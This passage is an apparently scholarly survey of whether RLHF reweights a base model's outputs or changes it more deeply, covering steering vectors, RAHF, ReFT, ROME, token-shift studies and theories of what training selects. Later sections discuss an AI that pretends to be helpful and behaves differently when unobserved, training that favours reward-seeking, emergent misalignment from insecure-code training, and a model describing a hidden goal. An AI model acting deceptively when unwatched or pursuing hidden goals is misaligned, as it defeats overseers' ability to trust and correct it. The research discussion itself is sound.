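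Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, find $v$ from pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same two-option question, but they end with different answer letters. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang. Answer A is yes, which shows corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, and answer B is no. The team runs both prompts through the model, records the activation $a_L$ at the answer letter in layer $L$, and averages the differences over a dataset $D$ of such pairs:

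$$v=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c_+,\,c_-)\in D}\big[a_L(p,c_+)-a_L(p,c_-)\big]$$

Here $p$ is the question, $c_+$ is the answer that shows the behavior, and $c_-$ is the answer that does not. Whatever the two prompts share mostly cancels out, and averaging over hundreds of pairs reduces the noise. The method has no loss function and needs no gradients. Computing a vector takes less than five minutes on one GPU.

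The team then added or subtracted the vector at every token after the user's prompt. In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the corrigibility vector raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. The sycophancy vector had little effect on multiple-choice questions, where the probability of the sycophantic answer was 0.63 without steering, 0.60 with the vector added and 0.56 with it subtracted. It had a larger effect on open-ended answers from the 7B model. Adding it raised GPT-4's sycophancy rating from 0.58 to 1.26, and subtracting it lowered the rating to 0.26. Fine-tuning the same model to choose the letters of sycophantic answers gave a rating of zero on open-ended answers, so the effect of that training did not carry over to free text.

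Panickssery and colleagues tested steering for side effects on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which they cut to two options per question. The model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. They conclude that steering does not significantly affect performance, but guessing would score 0.50, so a drop to 0.57 removes almost half of the model's margin over chance. Larger steering multipliers also made the text visibly worse.

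Vectors computed from the Llama 2 base model also steered the chat model, especially between layers 10 and 15. This suggests that the two models represent these behaviors along similar directions in those layers, even though the chat model was further trained with SFT and RLHF.

Steering does less well when compared with other ways of controlling a model. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The model had to work the concept into its answer while still following the user's instruction and writing fluently. The overall score, from 0 to 2, is the harmonic mean of the ratings for these three things, so a low rating on any one of them lowers the score sharply. Prompting averaged 0.89, while steering with a mean difference averaged 0.24. Raising $\alpha$ always made the model follow instructions less well.

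In the same experiments, linear probes were among the best methods at detecting whether a text contained a concept, scoring 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Yet steering along the probes' directions scored only 0.10. A direction can therefore reveal a property but be of little use for changing the model's behavior. Features from sparse autoencoders scored 0.17 at steering, but this score partly reflects how the team chose the features. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labeled features with a supervised procedure and came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA fine-tunes a model with fewer resources by keeping the original weight matrices fixed and adding to them the product of two much smaller trainable ones.

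### Training toward target activations

A steering vector has to be added every time the model runs, but training can build the shift into the weights instead. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Preferences through Representation Engineering* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) does this with preference data, which makes its method, representation alignment from human feedback (RAHF), the closest counterpart to RLHF among those discussed here. The paper starts from Llama 2 7B after SFT and uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

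The method first trains a copy of the model on human preferences, using one instruction that describes a good, honest assistant and another that describes a bad, dishonest one. Training makes preferred responses more likely under the good instruction than under the bad one, and does the reverse for rejected responses.

The researchers then put the same question and response through this copy twice, once with each instruction. At every token, they subtract the activations in layer $l$:

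$$v_l=A_l(\text{good instruction})-A_l(\text{bad instruction})$$

Because the question and response are identical in both runs, the difference comes from the instruction. In the last stage, they train LoRA matrices so that the final model's activations match those of the starting model plus a multiple of this difference:

$$\mathcal{L}=\big\|A_l^{\text{LoRA}}-(A_l^{\text{start}}+\alpha v_l)\big\|^2$$

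In an invented example, one coordinate of an activation is 2.0 in the starting model, and the good instruction makes it 0.3 higher than the bad one does. The researchers used $\alpha=5$, which makes the target 2.0 + 5 × 0.3 = 3.5. The loss depends on how far the coordinate is from 3.5, not on which token the model would produce next. The researchers applied this loss to alternate layers between layers 10 and 20 of the model's 32. A second version of the method trains two models, one on preferred and one on rejected responses, and subtracts the second model's activations from the first's.

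Liu and colleagues compared RAHF with preference training on the same data. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 judges whether a model's answer is better than one from an older OpenAI model. The first version of RAHF won 87.4% of these comparisons, DPO 83.7% and RLHF with PPO 44.7%. The PPO result is suspiciously low, since a model trained only to imitate the preferred responses won 73.5%. The comparison with DPO is therefore more informative. Human judges preferred RAHF to DPO in 41% of cases, preferred DPO in 21%, and rated the rest as ties. DPO did better on MT-Bench, a set of 80 harder two-turn questions, averaging 5.7 out of 10 against 5.5 for this version of RAHF. The two-model version scored slightly above DPO on both benchmarks. An activation target can thus do roughly as well as a preference loss on outputs, at least for a 7B model.

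General ability did not decline at the chosen settings. The average score over six benchmarks rose from 54.9 to 57.3, compared with 56.5 for DPO. Most of the gain came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The score on that benchmark rose from 42.7 to 52.3.

The results depend strongly on the settings, though. The win rate on AlpacaEval was 70.3% at $\alpha=1$ and 67.5% at $\alpha=10$. With the two-model version, moving the target to layers 20 to 30 cut the win rate from 87.0% to 26.9%. Raising $\alpha$ to 10 in that version lowered accuracy on grade-school math problems to 9%, compared with 15% for the starting model. The researchers attribute such damage to shifts so large that they disrupt the model's original representations.

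The preferences still entered through an output loss in the first stage. When the researchers skipped that stage and relied on how the starting model already processed the two instructions, the MT-Bench average was 4.4. What the starting model had already learned about being a "good assistant" was therefore not enough to reproduce the effect of training on the preference data.

### Learned edits to hidden states

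Representation finetuning (ReFT) also edits activations while the model runs, but learns the edit by gradient descent. *ReFT* (2024) defines its main version, LoReFT, as

$$\Phi(h)=h+R^\top(Wh+b-Rh)$$

The $r$ rows of the matrix $R$ are perpendicular to one another, have length 1, and span a small subspace of the activation space. LoReFT replaces the activation's coordinates in that subspace, $Rh$, with new ones, $Wh+b$, and leaves everything outside the subspace unchanged. With $r=1$, it changes a single coordinate. Steering would add the same amount to that coordinate every time, while LoReFT sets it to a value that depends on the whole activation.

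Training adjusts only $R$, $W$ and $b$, and the model's own weights stay frozen. It uses example responses and the same loss as SFT. Gradients pass back through the frozen layers to the edit. The edit applies only at a few positions at the start and end of the prompt, and the attention layers carry its effect to later tokens.

In one experiment, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B to follow instructions using responses from UltraFeedback, the dataset that Liu and colleagues used for RAHF. LoReFT won 85.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, against 81.5% for LoRA and 80.9% for fine-tuning every weight. With only 1,000 examples, it still won 81.9%. Its trainable parameters numbered just 0.0039% of the model's. An edit this small seems unlikely to have supplied the knowledge and fluency in those answers, so the base model must already have had most of it. But *ReFT* leaves open whether such edits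 create new causal pathways or change the strength of old ones.

LoReFT was weaker on arithmetic, averaging 42.6% across four sets of word problems with the original LLaMA 7B, compared with 46.9% for LoRA. The paper suggests that the effect of editing the prompt fades over a long chain of reasoning. Its main experiments test each model on the kind of task it was trained for, so they provide little evidence about side effects on other abilities. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, LoReFT scored 0.74, above LoRA at 0.62 and far above steering with a mean difference. LoReFT also edits activations, so much of steering's weakness in that comparison seems to come from how researchers choose the edit.

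### Rewriting a stored fact

The most targeted of these methods changes a single fact. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where a model recalls facts such as the location of the Space Needle. They added noise to the tokens naming the subject, which usually made the model lose the answer. They then repeated the noisy run while restoring one activation at a time to its original value. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single layer 15 activation at the subject's last token recovered an average of 8.7 points. Most of the effect there came from the MLP, the part of each layer that processes each token position separately.

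Their editing method, rank-one model editing (ROME), treats the second weight matrix $W$ of one MLP as a lookup table. An input vector, or key, represents the subject, and the matrix turns it into an output vector, or value, that carries facts about the subject. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first computes the key $k_*$ by averaging the MLP's internal activation over texts that end in "Space Needle". It then searches for a value $v_*$ that would make the model answer "Paris":

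$$v_*=\arg\min_z\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}-\log P_z(\text{Paris}\mid x_j,p)\;+\;\mathrm{KL}\big(P_z(\cdot\mid p')\,\big\|\,P(\cdot\mid p')\big)$$

$P_z$ is the model's distribution when $z$ replaces the MLP's output, $p$ is a prompt about the location, and the $x_j$ are short random texts placed before it. The second term compares predictions for a prompt such as "Space Needle is a" with those of the unedited model, so that the subject remains a landmark. It has the same form as the KL penalty in RLHF. Finally, a formula gives the new matrix:

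$$\hat W=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top,\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes in proportion to $(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k$, which is zero for many keys unrelated to the subject. The matrix $C$ summarizes which keys are common in Wikipedia text, and ROME uses it to change the outputs for those keys as little as possible. ROME changes weights in order to change what one layer represents when the model processes text about one subject. The edit uses one new fact and some sample text as data.

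Meng and colleagues tested their editing method, ROME, on thousands of false statements. After an edit to GPT-2 XL, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when the prompt was reworded. For related subjects whose answers should not change, the true answer still had the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also reached 100% on the edited statements, but only 40.4% on the related subjects. In one example, the edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine. ROME left the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan, unchanged, while fine-tuning changed it to biology, and two methods that use a second network to predict the weight changes made it medicine.

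A measure of varied wording fell slightly, from 626.6 to 621.9, and human readers found ROME's text somewhat less fluent than a fine-tuned model's. The researchers did not intend ROME for large-scale training. It edits one fact at a time, and only in one direction, so changing the model's output about the Space Needle does not change its output about Seattle's iconic landmark.

### Output and activation targets on the same task

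Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, gave both kinds of target the same job. A user asks a multiple-choice question and mentions liking a wrong answer. The aim is for the model to respond as if the user had asked the plain question. For the output target, the model trains to produce its own answer to the plain question when it sees the version with the hint. For the activation target, it minimizes

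$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\big\|h_{t,l}(\text{prompt with hint})-h^{\text{start}}_{t,l}(\text{plain prompt})\big\|^2$$

averaged over all layers $l$ and over the tokens $t$ at the end of the prompt that both versions share. The team also ran DPO, with the answer to the plain question as the preferred response and the answer to the hinted question as the rejected one.

Before any training, the researchers copied the plain prompt's activations into the hinted run. This raised the rate at which Gemma 2 2B avoided the suggested wrong answer from 49% to 86%. Activation training raised it to 64%, so the model learned only part of the shift that copying produced.

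Activation training and output training reduced sycophancy about equally across the models tested. DPO was extremely effective on Gemma 2 2B but was the worst method on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the largest model in the study. Activation training also improved MMLU accuracy in some cases, although it never trained on a response. A second task was to keep refusing harmful requests when users disguise them. Gemini 2.5 Flash complied with 5.7% of disguised harmful requests after output training and 38.1% after activation training. But the output-trained model also answered fewer harmless requests that looked harmful, 75.5% compared with 88.3% after activation training.

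Which target works better depends on the behavior. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) added two more internal targets, MLP activations and attention patterns. Both worked better than output training against sycophancy. But output training almost eliminated the distressed-sounding replies that Gemma 3 27B gives after a user repeatedly rejects its answers, while all three internal targets made those replies more common than before training.

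### How RLHF differs from direct editing

| Method | What training optimizes | Where the loss applies | Data | Do weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Reward minus KL penalty | Outputs | Human comparisons, prompts | Yes |
| Steering by mean difference | Nothing; $v$ is an average | No loss | Contrasting prompts | No |
| RAHF | Match to shifted activations | Activations, after a first stage on outputs | Preference pairs | Yes, through LoRA |
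| ReFT | Probability of example responses | Outputs | Example responses | No; a learned edit runs alongside |
| ROME | Probability of one new fact, with a KL penalty | Outputs, then one layer's value | One fact, sample text | Yes, in one matrix |

The methods in the table do not divide neatly into those that change outputs and those that change representations. RLHF's weight updates also change activations, unless training happens to alter only the final matrix. Direct edits also change output probabilities, which is usually why people make them.

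Steering at the very last layer even has the form of a tilt. Let $u_a$ be the row of the final matrix for token $a$. Leaving aside the rescaling step that many transformers apply first, the probability of $a$ is proportional to $e^{u_a\cdot h}$. After steering, it becomes

$$p'(a)\propto p(a)\,e^{\alpha\,u_a\cdot v}$$

This is the original distribution with each token's probability multiplied by an exponential. In the earlier example about the sky, the reference model follows "Air scatters" with "blue" 17% of the time and "sunlight" 83%. If the exponent for "blue" is 1 higher than for "sunlight", the probability of "blue" rises to 35%, as in the ideal RLHF policy at β = 1. But this vector favors "blue" by the same amount in every other sentence, while the ideal policy's factor depends on what is likely to follow. An edit in a middle layer can have effects that depend on context, because later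 layers process it together with the other activations.

Almost any output distribution can be written as the original distribution reweighted by some reward, so the outputs alone can't show whether a change came from RLHF or from an edit to the model's internal representations. The data used may not distinguish the two methods either. For example, *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) uses the same contrasting descriptions of values to train with DPO and to compute steering vectors.

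RLHF and activation training differ in where the objective applies. RLHF rewards responses, whatever activations produce them, while the last stage of RAHF specifies the activations and places no condition on the next token. ReFT and ROME use output losses, as RLHF does, but restrict the change to a chosen place in the network. A preference objective can also be restricted in this way. *YaPO* (2026) describes an earlier method, BiPO, that learns a steering vector with a loss modeled on DPO while the weights stay frozen. It then extends the idea to sparse autoencoder features.

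The choice of training objective measurably affects a model's internals. Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B separately on an output loss and an activation loss, tracking both losses each time. Output training made the answers to plain and hinted prompts more alike but moved the activations for those prompts further apart. Activation training brought the activations closer together but barely reduced the output loss. Gautam and colleagues found that their three internal targets acted through a shared pathway in the residual stream, while output training learned a different direction. Output training in these experiments meant imitating responses, so the results do not show which internal changes would come from training with a reward model on freshly sampled responses.

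## The case that training reweights what the base model already contains

People who hold the reweighting view often point to how little fine-tuning it takes to turn a base model into an assistant. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on 1,000 example responses, and the resulting model, LIMA, followed instructions well. They took this as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, where "alignment" means training a model to act as an assistant. The hypothesis, as quoted in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026), is that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training", and alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. On this view, good answers are already among the many things a base model can write, and training makes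 it write them by default.

LIMA is indirect evidence that RLHF reweights what the base model already contains, because Zhou and colleagues used SFT alone. A small dataset also doesn't guarantee a small change, because fine-tuning on it can alter every weight in the network.

### Which tokens change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence by comparing models one token at a time. They had an assistant, such as Llama 2 7B Chat, respond to a prompt by always choosing its most likely next token. At every position in the response, they gave the base model the same prompt and the response up to that point, then recorded how highly it ranked the token the assistant had chosen next. A position is unshifted if the base model also ranks that token first, marginal if it ranks it second or third, and shifted if it ranks it fourth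 or lower.

Over 1,000 prompts, the Llama 2 base model ranked 77.7% of the assistant's tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. The remaining 7.8% were shifted, slightly more than the 5–7% the paper reports for its three pairs of models. Only one of the three assistants, Llama 2 Chat, was trained with RLHF. The other two were trained with SFT only, and their results were similar.

The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "Hello", "Here", "However" and the "1" that begins a list. Others concerned safety and refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". Facts appeared mostly at unshifted positions. For example, the base model ranked "Chihuahua" first where it was the answer in one response. The gap between the models also narrowed as responses went on. Soon after the fifth token, the assistant's choice ranked higher than fifth on average in the base model.

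Lin and colleagues also turned base models into assistants without further training. Their prompt, URIAL, contains general instructions and three example answers in a polished assistant style. On 1,000 instructions from nine datasets, base models with this prompt matched or beat two trained assistants, Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 2 70B Chat. A prompt changes no weights, so the base models must already have been able to produce responses of this quality. This is better evidence for the reweighting view than the token counts are.

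The token counts can make the change look smaller than it is. The method gives the base model the assistant's preceding words at every step, so it doesn't test whether the base model would have written them itself. It also misses changes in probability, because a token whose rank stays the same counts as unshifted even if its probability rises from 0.3 to 0.99. And a single common word, such as "cannot" at the start of a refusal, can determine the rest of the response.

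The changes in probability at each shifted token also multiply over a response. In a 300-token response, a 7.8% share of shifted tokens is about 23 tokens. The base model gives a token it ranks fourth or lower a probability of at most 1/4. Suppose the assistant gives each of these 23 tokens a probability of at least 1/2, and the two models agree on all the others. The whole response is then at least 2<sup>23</sup>, or about 8 million, times as likely under the assistant as under the base model, a difference of about 16 nats. If this were typical, best-of-n sampling from the base model would need more than 20 million samples per answer to produce as large a change. So even when few tokens shift, the total change can be much too large for literal reranking.

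### Nudging a base model with a few tokens

If an assistant differs from its base model at only a few tokens, supplying those tokens should make the base model behave like the assistant. Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) tried this in *Nudging*, using tokens from a much smaller assistant.

To avoid running the large chat model, the method uses the base model's uncertainty to predict where the two would disagree. At these positions, the base model usually spreads its probability over many tokens. On math problems, when the top token of Llama 2 70B had a probability below 0.1, the base model disagreed with its chat version more than 90% of the time. The base model therefore writes until the probability of its top token falls below a threshold, 0.4 for Llama 2. A small assistant model then adds one word, and the base model continues from there. The small assistant also determines when the response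 ends, and it contributes about 10% of the tokens.

In one problem, 43 students try out for a basketball team and 26 get called back. Asked how many weren't called back, the base model Llama 2 70B immediately answers 21. When a 13B chat model supplies the words "Sure, I'd" and later "So, let's", the base model works through the problem and correctly answers 17.

The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge.

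| Models (large, small) | Large base model | Small assistant | Large assistant | Large base model, nudged by small assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B, 7B) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 56.7 | 57.9 |
| Gemma 2 (27B, 2B) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 74.4 | 70.3 |
| OLMo (7B, 1B) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 39.2 | 40.8 |

One task asks the model to join the last letters of several words. The large Gemma base model solved 6.7% of these problems and the small assistant 4.7%, but together they solved 86.0%, more than the large assistant's 82.0%. The small assistant is unlikely to have supplied the ability, since it solved so few problems alone. More likely, the base model could already do the task but needed a cue to approach it the right way.

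Nudging doesn't recover all of the large assistant's performance. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the nudged Gemma model solved 74.6%, compared with 85.4% for the large assistant. The cues also come from a model that has been through post-training, so the experiments show that a few well-chosen words can have a large effect, but not how much a model has to learn to choose them.

### Supervised fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning

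In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) applied Lin and colleagues' token-shift measure to SFT and GRPO separately. They trained models on reasoning problems they had generated from programming contests, with a reward for correct answers.

| Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT and RLHF, Llama 2 7B Chat (Lin and colleagues) | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
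| SFT on reasoning problems (*The Imitation Game*) | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| GRPO on reasoning problems (*The Imitation Game*) | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

GRPO changed far fewer tokens than SFT but improved performance at least as much. With Qwen3 4B, for example, the average score on general reasoning rose from 58.9 to 61.6 with SFT and to 62.7 with GRPO. The few tokens that GRPO shifted included "count", "sum", "operation" and "determined". These have more to do with working out an answer than with an assistant's style, so the result fits reweighting better than the idea that training only teaches a style.

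Some of the difference between the methods may come from the training settings. SFT ran for about 1,500 steps on solutions from another model, while GRPO ran for 190 steps with a learning rate one fifth as high. The starting models had also been through post-training. However, *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found a similar pattern relative to a base model, Qwen3-14B-Base. Reinforcement learning on math shifted token ranks less than SFT did, and it favored logical connectives such as "But" and "So".

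Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, tested whether the few changed tokens account for the gains. They compared Qwen2.5 32B, which solved about 8% of the problems from a 2024 US math competition, with a version trained with GRPO, which solved about 25%. At each position they measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models' next-token distributions. The divergence, which ranges from zero for identical distributions to a maximum of log 2, was close to zero at more than 98% of positions.

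In the next experiment, the base model wrote the answers, but the trained model chose the next token wherever the divergence passed a threshold. Changing about 38 tokens per answer, or 4%, raised accuracy to the trained model's level. In the reverse experiment, the trained model wrote the answers, and replacing about 29 tokens per answer with the base model's choices brought accuracy back down to 8%. A stronger model, trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty, solved 45% of the problems. Matching its accuracy required about 280 of its tokens per answer, or 8%.

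Even at the positions that changed most, the trained model usually favored a token that the base model had ranked highly. Its first choice was among the base model's top three more than 90% of the time after GRPO and more than 80% after DAPO. Only about 5% of DAPO's first choices at these positions had a probability below 0.01 in the base model. According to the paper, these rare choices may still matter, since the better-performing model had more of them. And although the base model gave most of the 280 tokens a reasonable chance individually, it might almost never choose all of them in the same answer. The models were also trained on verifiable rewards, not human preferences.

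### Counting the bits needed to adapt a model

Words such as "knowledge" and "superficial" leave a lot of room for disagreement. Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace them with a measurable quantity, task complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_{P}\{\operatorname{len}(P):\operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

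where $P_\theta$ is a program that can use the model. Without a model, a program that solves math problems written in English would presumably have to be very long. With a good pretrained model, it might need only a prompt. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks have high complexity by themselves but low complexity given a pretrained model.

No method can compute the shortest program in general, so the researchers searched for short ones, each of which sets an upper limit on the shortest program's length. Some of their programs contain a prompt, some contain examples for fine-tuning the model, and some contain LoRA weights. They compressed the text using the model's predictions, so that a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/1,000 takes about ten. They didn't count standard software libraries toward the length.

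Very short programs raised GSM8K scores substantially. Without adaptation, the three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised the score of the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%, and one of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%.

In tests of the 7B version of Olmo 3 on GSM8K, the best program scored 1.1% with random weights. With pretrained weights, the best scored 67.6% but needed about 0.6 megabytes. After post-training, making the program longer than 1.25 kilobytes brought little improvement, and the paper's conclusion puts the length needed for high performance at less than a kilobyte. The researchers conclude that pretraining makes strong performance reachable and post-training makes it much easier to reach. Shorter programs may have been enough after post-training partly because the post-training data included GSM8K's own training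 problems.

The measure counts the length of the finished program but not the work of finding it. A short prompt may result from a long search, so an ability that takes few bits to bring out could still be hard for a user to find. The length also doesn't directly describe the network's internals, because a program with a handful of training examples can change every weight. We can't infer the length from the size of the weight change either. Even at one bit per weight, storing a change to a 3-billion-parameter model takes 3 billion bits, about 100 times the size of the GSM8K training set that the team used.

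The same kind of counting limits how much information human feedback can provide. Ranking nine responses without ties provides at most $\log_2(9!)\approx 18.5$ bits, so the rankings for InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts contain at most about 76 kilobytes of human judgment. The judgments alone therefore seem unlikely to teach a model much about the world, although the prompts and ranked responses contain far more information.

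### RLHF as conditioning on an observation

Predicting how a trained model will respond to an unfamiliar prompt requires a theory of what training selects, which counts of tokens or bits don't provide. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) starts from the idea that a base model predicts text by inferring what sort of world produced it. For example, a model with little information about Evan Hubinger might read that he is leaving the San Francisco Bay Area and infer that he is going home to his family. A model whose training data mentioned that he grew up in the Bay Area might infer an earthquake instead. A prompt can condition the model only on what someone could observe, such as a report of an earthquake, and not on the earthquake itself.

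The RLHF conditioning hypothesis extends this to training. It proposes that a model after RLHF is still a predictor of this kind, but predicts what would follow given some further observation, such as that the text meets certain criteria. The main alternative is that RLHF produces an agent with goals of its own. *Interactions with other approaches*, a post based on the same paper, cites the Bayesian reading of KL-penalized training in support of the hypothesis.

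Many ways of conditioning the base model fit the same reward. If labelers reward helpful answers, the model might learn to predict what a very helpful AI would say, or what an AI pretending to be helpful would say. Both earn high reward in training, but they could behave differently when nobody is checking.

The tilted distribution shows how this could happen. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of a base model's responses read like an honest expert's, 5% read like a flatterer's, and the rest are useless. If labelers reward the expert-like and flatterer-like responses equally, the ideal policy drops most of the useless responses but keeps the other two kinds in their original ratio of 2 to 1. When a user later states a false belief, up to a third of the responses might agree with it, even though no labeler ever rewarded agreement with a falsehood.

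The hypothesis therefore predicts that behavior on new prompts depends on both the reward and which explanation of the rewarded text was most plausible before RLHF. This prediction is definite only if a person could describe the observation the model is conditioned on, because nearly every trained model is, in a loose sense, a "conditioned" version of its reference model.

Hubinger and colleagues do not claim that RLHF always works this way, and they are unsure whether prediction is the best framework for it. They note that the Bayesian account does not predict the loss of variety known as mode collapse when rewards are equal, so trained models may differ from conditioned predictors in other ways too. They also doubt that the exact Bayesian result holds when developers limit the KL divergence by stopping training early instead of using an explicit penalty, as they often do, but suspect that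 the difference may not matter much in practice.

### Post-training as evidence about a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a more specific account of what training selects. During pretraining, a model learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. Post-training then refines one character, the Assistant, and users interact mainly with that character. Each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is, so one can predict the example's effect by asking what sort of character would give that response to that prompt.

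The persona account predicts that narrow training can have broad effects, because training that makes a character more likely also brings out that character's other traits. Several experiments have found such effects. Models trained to write insecure code also produced text expressing a desire to harm humans. Models trained to use archaic bird names also gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late nineteenth century.

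A variation on the insecure-code experiment gives better support. When the prompts asked for insecure code, training on the same code no longer made the model broadly misaligned. Writing insecure code on request is not a sign of malice, so the examples no longer suggested a malicious character. This difference is hard to explain only by which responses became more likely, because the responses were the same.

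Some behavior also seems to come from characters in the pretraining data. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors". When someone started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a standard example in writing about AI takeover. Post-training probably didn't reward either response. Marks and colleagues add evidence from inside the network, including that sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually still work on the assistant.

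Much of this case explains results that were already known, which weakens it. If training on insecure code had produced no wider change, a supporter could have explained that too, by saying that most insecure code comes from careless programmers, not malicious ones. The absence of a wider change would have been harder to explain for the bird names, since people who use nineteenth-century names are more likely to be writing in the nineteenth century. Predictions made before an experiment would be more convincing. Both experiments also trained models on fixed examples, so they are not direct evidence about RLHF.

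Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior the persona selection model explains, whether the network might have goals apart from the character's, and whether the account will hold as training grows. The persona selection model also doesn't require post-training to be superficial, since it concerns the Assistant's traits and a character can acquire new skills. But it suggests why a small amount of information could have a large effect. Picking one character out of a thousand equally likely ones takes about 10 bits, yet the choice can affect the answer to every prompt.

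### Gains that keep growing with more data

Raghavendra and colleagues objected to the superficial alignment hypothesis in 2024. They found that on many tasks a few examples are not enough to reach the best performance, and that scores keep rising with more fine-tuning. They argued that performance should level off quickly if the base model already had the ability. Lambert has made a similar argument.

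Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the answer depends on the target score. A half-kilobyte program took Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on GSM8K, a 150-kilobyte program took it to 78.4%, and much longer programs added little. A very short program can therefore be enough to do well on a task, even if a slightly higher score requires a much longer one. An experiment that looks only for the point where gains stop would miss how well the short program does.

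This answers the objection, but it also weakens the hypothesis. The original claim was that models learn almost all their knowledge and capabilities in pretraining. The revised claim is that short programs can achieve high scores on many tasks, with no fixed threshold for "short" or "high". Long programs provide little support for the hypothesis. The pretrained version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, needed a 6.2-gigabyte program to reach its best score on GSM8K. That is about enough to store a new set of weights at 16 bits each, so the program could in principle replace the model instead of drawing on it.

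Chen and colleagues raised a different objection in 2025. They counted knowledge as superficial only if retraining the final layer is enough to bring it out, and found that math reasoning needs more than that. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to restrict the term this way. Their definition measures something different, the length of the program needed, and even a very short program may have to change the middle of the network.

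Post-training also raised the best scores that any program reached. For SmolLM3, the highest score rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Some programs for the pretrained model stored a full set of retrained weights, so a lack of space can't explain the gap. The search may have missed better programs, or post-training may have taught the model something that neither pretraining nor the data for those programs had supplied.

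## The case that training does more than reweight

The evidence for reweighting comes mostly from outputs. Training shifts few tokens, and a short prompt can replace much of it. One objection is that this evidence describes the model's responses but not what training did to the network. Another is that the outputs themselves don't fit reweighting, because trained models' responses don't follow the tilted distribution.

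### What reward does to a network

The best-known argument about how training changes a network comes from *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022), an essay about reinforcement learning in general. Alex Turner argues that reward is only a signal that changes the weights, not the trained network's goal, and that it "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". In his example, someone eats pizza with friends, and the taste triggers reward in the brain. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the meal, such as the thought that the pizza shop is nearby. Because these thoughts were not about reward, the person becomes more inclined to go out for pizza, not to pursue reward for its own sake.

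Suppose labelers reward a good explanation of why the sky is blue. An update could make that explanation, say, three times as likely by strengthening either the model's recall of physics or its imitation of a patient teacher. These two changes would have different effects on the model's answers to a question about tax law, but the reweighting formula gives only the factor of three.

Turner first wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but later said this is not true in general. Gradient descent changes whichever weights would make the response more likely. If a feature is active while the model answers but doesn't affect the answer, gradient descent can change the weights so that it does. Training can therefore create new connections as well as strengthen existing ones.

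Much of this is compatible with the reweighting view. Turner suspects that updates work most easily through a network's existing abstractions. He also holds that reward can create entirely new lines of thought, but his essay contains no measurements of how often that happens. The essay shows that a list of changed probabilities is an incomplete account of training, but it doesn't show that the missing part is large.

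### Replies to Turner

Critics reply that gradient descent favors whatever earns more reward. They argue that a network that understands its situation and chooses whatever it expects to score well will do at least as well as one that just tries to do the task, and better wherever the two strategies differ. In an essay on the Cold Takes blog, Ajeya Cotra argues that expecting training to miss such a strategy amounts to claiming to know of a specific, consistent flaw in gradient descent. She would want researchers to predict such flaws correctly many times before relying on one.

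Turner answers that selecting for something does not guarantee that the resulting system will pursue it. Evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced people who mostly want other things. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a training maze is the only red object, training favors seeking red objects just as strongly as seeking the goal.

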